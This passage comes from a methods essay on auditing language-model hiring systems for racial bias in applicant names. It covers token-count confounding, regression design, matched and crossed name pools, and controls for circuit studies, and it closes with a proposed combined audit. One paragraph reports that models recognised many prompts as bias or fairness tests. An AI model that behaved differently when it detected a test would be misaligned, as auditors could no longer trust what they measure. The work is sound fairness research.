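Black-associated names: 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 56 = 57.2 per cent

The audit reports a racial gap of 2 points. The gap disappears if the auditor compares only names with the same token count, because both groups have a rate of 60 per cent for single-token names and 56 per cent for split ones.

The 2 points still matter for fairness, because real applicants apply under their own names and an employer who used this model would interview fewer people with Black-associated names. An and Rudinger similarly write that even if tokenization were the main reason models treat names differently, finding this out would not by itself resolve the fairness concern, though it might suggest a technical solution. Whether to adjust for token count depends on what the auditor wants to know.

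### The total effect and the effect of perceived race

The total effect of a name is the change in the output when one name replaces another, whatever the cause. The effect of perceived race is the part of that change that occurs because the model infers a different race for the applicant. In the example, the total effect is 2 points and the effect of perceived race is zero. If the model also penalised applicants it inferred to be Black by 1 point, the total effect would be 3 points, and comparing names with equal token counts would reduce the measured difference to 1 point.

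The word "perceived" matters because audit studies change only the information a decision-maker receives (*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding*, 2022).

Employers, regulators and applicants mostly need the total effect, because it shows who loses interviews. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes the legal background. The European Union's AI Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk. In the United States, the four-fifths rule treats a selection procedure as suspect if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's. The rule compares outcomes regardless of their cause. The model in the example would pass easily, with a ratio of 57.2 / 59.2, or 0.97. A stricter model that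 called back 10 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of the other would have the same 2-point gap but a ratio of 0.80, exactly at the limit.

A developer who wants to repair the model also needs to know about perceived race. Telling the model to ignore race would do nothing about a penalty for split names, whereas hiding the names would remove both that penalty and any penalty based on race. Researchers who claim that a model discriminates by race need the same information, as do circuit researchers looking for the components responsible.

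Estimating the total effect also requires a realistic name pool. Most audits use names that signal race strongly, but in the New York birth records that Gaddis used, only 18.9 per cent of Black children had a name that Black mothers gave more often than White mothers did. If the 2-point penalty applied only to those names, the gap between all Black and all White applicants would be about 0.4 points (0.189 × 2). To estimate that gap, an auditor has to draw names in proportion to how many applicants have them, including names such as Michael that are weak signals of race.

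An auditor measuring the effect of perceived race can hold a name's token count and frequency constant, because both are set before the model infers anything about the applicant. Controlling for the income that the model infers from the name, however, can cause the post-treatment bias described earlier. Even with token count held constant, a comparison among names split into several tokens will understate the model's reaction to race if the model recognises race less reliably from such names. The auditor should therefore check how reliably the model recognises race at each token count.

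### Matching and crossing

In a matched design, the auditor pairs each Black-associated name with a White-associated one of the same token count and similar frequency, length and perceived class. Nayeem and Rafiei used this approach within each group to pair single-token names with names split into several tokens. A matched comparison is easy to explain and doesn't require the auditor to know how frequency affects the output.

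The main drawback of matching is that it excludes many names. A very common White-associated name may have no Black-associated counterpart, and the names that can be matched may be unusual for their group. Matching also leaves unmeasured differences, such as how often each name appeared in the training text. Names with the same token count under one tokenizer may have different counts under another, so the auditor has to recheck the list for every new model.

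In a crossed design, the auditor chooses names for every combination of the relevant properties. Two groups, two frequency bands and two token counts make eight combinations, each with the same number of names. Medical researchers have used the same idea to separate the effects of race and class. *Non-agency interventions* describes an experiment in which neonatologists, doctors who treat newborn babies, read about a woman in imminent labour. The experimenters randomised both her race and her socioeconomic status. Crossing the properties of names also shows whether splitting a name into several tokens disadvantages one group more than the other, which a comparison of only single-token names cannot show.

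A crossed name pool has equal numbers of names in every combination, which no real group of applicants has, but the auditor can restore the real proportions afterwards by weighting the results. In the opening example, a crossed design would find rates of 60 and 56 per cent in both groups. Weighting these rates 80 to 20 for White-associated names and 30 to 70 for Black-associated names gives the original 59.2 and 57.2 per cent. The same set of runs can therefore provide both the adjusted and the total effect.

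### A regression for name swaps

Regression makes use of names that have no close match. A suitable model is:

Y = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × log frequency + b₃ × extra tokens + name + prompt + error

Y is the model's output, such as a rating or the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". "Group" is 1 for a White-associated name and 0 for a Black-associated one, and "extra tokens" is the number of tokens in the name after the first. The coefficient b₁ is the gap between groups for names of equal frequency and token count. In the opening example, b₁ is 2 if the auditor leaves out the term for extra tokens. If the auditor includes it, b₁ is 0, and b₃ is −4 if every split name has two tokens.

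The "name" term is the amount by which one name's results differ from what its group, frequency and token count predict. The "prompt" term is the amount by which the model rates one résumé above or below the others. Statisticians usually treat both as random draws from a wider population and call them random intercepts. Vohra and Ravikiran included a random intercept for each application and each pair of first and last names.

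If an analysis has no term for names, a large number of responses can make a small name pool look adequate. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), an audit that varied the founder behind a startup pitch, made 5,400 calls in each run of a model, or 900 for each of six national or ethnic origins. But each origin had only six names, which the paper lists as a limitation. The names came from ChatGPT, and nobody checked what origin or gender they suggested to people.

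Repeating prompts does not reduce the error from the choice of names. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Haim, Salinas and Nyarko ran each of 42 prompts 100 times with each of 40 names, for 168,000 responses. Using 160 names and 25 repeats would have produced the same number of responses but halved the error from the choice of names. More names also help with the problem of compound treatments that Yang and colleagues describe. One remedy they take from causal inference is to vary how the text expresses a feature and show that the effect stays the same.

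Agreement between name lists can be misleading. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) measured how adding a user's name changed models' medical, salary and legal advice, using names from three published lists with little overlap. The changes correlated at about 0.99 between lists, but they also correlated at about 0.99 between Black-associated and White-associated names. The agreement may therefore only show that models respond in the same way to any stored name, which is little evidence on whether the lists would produce the same racial gap.

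Because each name belongs to only one group, a regression with a name term may be unable to separate differences between groups from differences between the few names in each. When Vohra and Ravikiran enlarged their hiring experiment, their first analysis gave an interval five times as wide as before, despite using four times the data. They then dropped the name term and instead allowed for similarities within each set of four applications. This gave intervals of a reasonable width, but the new analysis treats the names as fixed. Its conclusion extends to other names only because a separate check had found very small differences between individual names.

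Each résumé also needs to be shown under every name, so that differences between résumés aren't mistaken for effects of the names. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, the schedule happened to put Black-associated names on weaker applications, which had an average rating of 2.96, compared with 3.39 for the others. This produced an apparent racial gap of 0.32 standard deviations. When they compared names on the same applications, the wording they were testing changed the gap by only 0.01.

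### When the groups barely overlap

Regression cannot separate race from token count if nearly all White-associated names are single tokens and nearly all Black-associated names are split. With r for the correlation between group and token count, the standard error of b₁ grows by a factor of:

1 / √(1 − r²)

If the shares are 80 and 30 per cent, as in the opening example, and each group has the same number of names, r is about 0.50 and the standard error grows by 16 per cent. If the shares were 98 and 2 per cent, r would be 0.96, the standard error would be 3.6 times as large, and the auditor would need about 13 times as many names for the same precision. At 100 and 0 per cent, no number of names would be enough.

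Poor overlap in frequency is harder to notice. Suppose every White-associated name has more than 10,000 bearers and every Black-associated name has fewer than 2,000. The software will still estimate b₁, but the estimate will depend on the assumption that the effect of frequency follows the same straight line across the gap. Before fitting the regression, the auditor should count the names in each combination of group, frequency band and token count, and limit the conclusion to the range where both groups have names.

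Circuit researchers face the same shortage when they look for single-token names. An and Rudinger found too few names for Black and Hispanic women. With GPT-2's tokenizer, the shortage also affected Asian women (10 names) and Hispanic men (9), against a target of 30 for each group.

Restricting an audit to single-token names makes the groups comparable but the name pool unrepresentative. In the opening example, such an audit would exclude the 70 per cent of Black-associated names that are penalized, and so would find no gap. The result would be correct for single-token names, but an employer could easily take it to mean that the whole system is fair.

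### Controls for circuit studies

Many of these controls also apply to activation patching. Circuit researchers already use separate prompts to find a circuit and to test it. Zhang and colleagues divided 60,000 IOI prompts by name pair, using 42,584 to find the missing attention heads and 17,416 to choose among candidate circuits. The chosen circuit's agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points in the main test and by 0.85 on a further 5,200 prompts, so results from even a careful test can be slightly better than those from the next.

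Dividing by pair keeps Sara and Courtney together in one set, but Sara can still appear in the other set with a different name. A stricter split would divide the names themselves, so that no name used to discover the circuit appears in the test. Each half should contain the same mix of groups, frequencies and token counts. Otherwise, if the circuit fails on new names, the reason could be either that it depends on particular names or that the second half contains a different kind of name.

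Researchers should also report the logit difference for each name, both when it is the right answer and when it is the repeated name, because an average across names can hide a circuit that works well for Mary but badly for Keisha.

To find components that respond to a group, a researcher can compare patches between groups with patches inside one group. For each component:

group part = average size of the effect across groups − average size of the effect within groups

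Suppose patching a head between a White-associated and a Black-associated name changes the logit difference by 0.30 on average, ignoring sign. If patching it between two White-associated names changes it by 0.25, only 0.05 is left to attribute to the group. The researcher should also report the signed average, because a head can consistently shift the logit difference towards one group without having unusually large effects.

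Invented names are another useful control. A made-up name has no bearers or history, so a circuit that handles it correctly cannot depend on facts about the name. It may still sound like a name from some group, and a tokenizer will usually split it. A fair comparison therefore uses rare real names with the same number of tokens. If the model fails equally often on both, the splitting is a more likely cause than the lack of history.

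When names span several tokens, swapping them requires a rule for matching positions between prompts. Zhang and colleagues label many positions by role, such as the right name, the repeated name and the last word of the prompt. Their scheme could also label the first and last tokens of each name. If both names in a swap have two tokens, all later words line up. If one has an extra token, matching by role finds the corresponding words, but the copied activations also carry information about their old positions. Adding a neutral word before the shorter name restores the alignment but adds another difference between the prompts.

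The score has to change too. If a tokenizer splits Emilee into "Emi" and "lee", the probability of the whole name is:

log P(Emilee) = log P("Emi") + log P("lee" after "Emi")

Looking only at the first token would not distinguish the names if both began with "Emi". Whole-name scores are best compared between names with the same number of tokens, because each extra token can only lower the total.

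### One design for an audit and a circuit study

The proposed design below combines the practices above. It uses the same names to measure a hiring model's decisions and to trace what happens inside the model. No study described so far has run the whole design.

The name pool consists of 160 first names in 40 sets of four. The names in a set share a gender and have similar frequency, length and perceived class. Each set has two White-associated names and two Black-associated names, and in each pair one name is one token long and the other is two. Half of the sets contain women's names and half contain men's. Frequency varies between sets so that the regression can estimate its effect.

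This requires 20 single-token names for each combination of race and gender, which rules out GPT-2 small. Nayeem and Rafiei found 25 such names for each combination in Llama 3.1 8B and two other models. Llama is a good choice because the *MIB* benchmark also uses it for the IOI task.

The audit pairs each of 60 résumés with all 160 names and two wordings of the instruction, for 19,200 prompts in total. Forty of the résumés should be borderline cases, which the auditor can find by first running résumés without names. The instruction should resemble the one in the deployed system, because its wording can affect the results. In *EQUITRIAGE*, asking DeepSeek-V3.1 to reason step by step raised its flip rate from 12.0 to 57.5 per cent.

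Each prompt should contain only one application, because this reduces, but does not eliminate, the risk that the model will recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models what a request had been for. When the question was open, the models described 89 per cent of side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as bias tests, but none of the prompts with a single application. When the question was multiple-choice, they called many of the single-application prompts fairness tests too.

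Four controls add 2,400 prompts each. Three of them use ten of the 40 sets and one wording:

- a benign edit to every résumé
- a weaker version of every résumé, with a change small enough to lower callbacks by only a few points in a trial run
- an exact repeat of the original prompts

The fourth puts 20 invented names on all 60 résumés with both wordings. Within-group swaps need no extra runs, because the main experiment already pairs each résumé with many names from the same group. Asking the model what race each of the 160 names suggests brings the total to about 29,000 prompts.

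If scores for names in the same group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the overall racial gap due to the choice of names is 3 × √(2/80), or about 0.5 points. The standard error is 0.7 points for the gap among names with the same token count, and about 0.9 points for the difference between the gaps at one and two tokens. The design could therefore easily miss a split penalty that is 1 point larger for one group. The auditor can report the gap with and without the terms for frequency and token count. To estimate the total effect, the auditor needs to weight the results using real applicant records.

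For the circuit study, the researcher uses 20 of the 40 sets for discovery and the other 20 for testing. IOI is a comparison task in which race should be irrelevant. Each name is the right answer in 50 sentences and the repeated name in 50 others, for a total of 8,000 sentences. The two names in a sentence have the same number of tokens and different first tokens. At its error rate of about 0.9 per cent, GPT-2 small would make only about 70 errors, too few to compare names, so the main measure should be the score difference for each name.

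On the hiring prompts, the researcher patches between three kinds of name pair, with 80 pairs of each. The names in a pair differ only in race, only in token count, or in neither. With ten borderline résumés per name pair, each half of the study has 1,200 pairs of prompts. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, so patching each one for every prompt pair would take over a million runs per half. Zhang and colleagues handled a similar problem by choosing candidates with a fast approximation and then testing those exactly.

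An attention head that responds strongly to a change in the race a name suggests, but hardly at all to a change in the name's token count, is unlikely to be responding to how the name is split into tokens.

| Part of the design | Already tested | Only suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Name pool | Matched pairs (Nayeem and Rafiei); crossing race, gender and token count (An and Rudinger) | Sets of four; weights from applicant records |
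| Résumés | Every name on every application (Vohra and Ravikiran) | Choosing mostly borderline cases in advance |
| Audit controls | Benign edits (Yang and colleagues); within-group swaps (*EQUITRIAGE*); planted differences (Vohra and Ravikiran) | A weaker résumé with an effect as small as the bias sought |
| Discovery and testing | Separate name pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | Separate names with the same mix of groups in each half |
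| Patching | Labelling positions by role (Zhang and colleagues) | Comparing patches across race, across token count and within groups; names of two tokens |
| Invented names | – | Use in both the audit and the circuit study |

The design leaves out Hispanic- and Asian-associated names and all names of three or more tokens. Adding the two groups would double the number of names, and single-token Hispanic-associated names are scarce in some tokenizers. To match names on perceived class as well, an auditor would probably have to collect ratings for many of them, because the design needs 160 first names with particular token counts and the published dataset of Crabtree and colleagues rates 600 full names.
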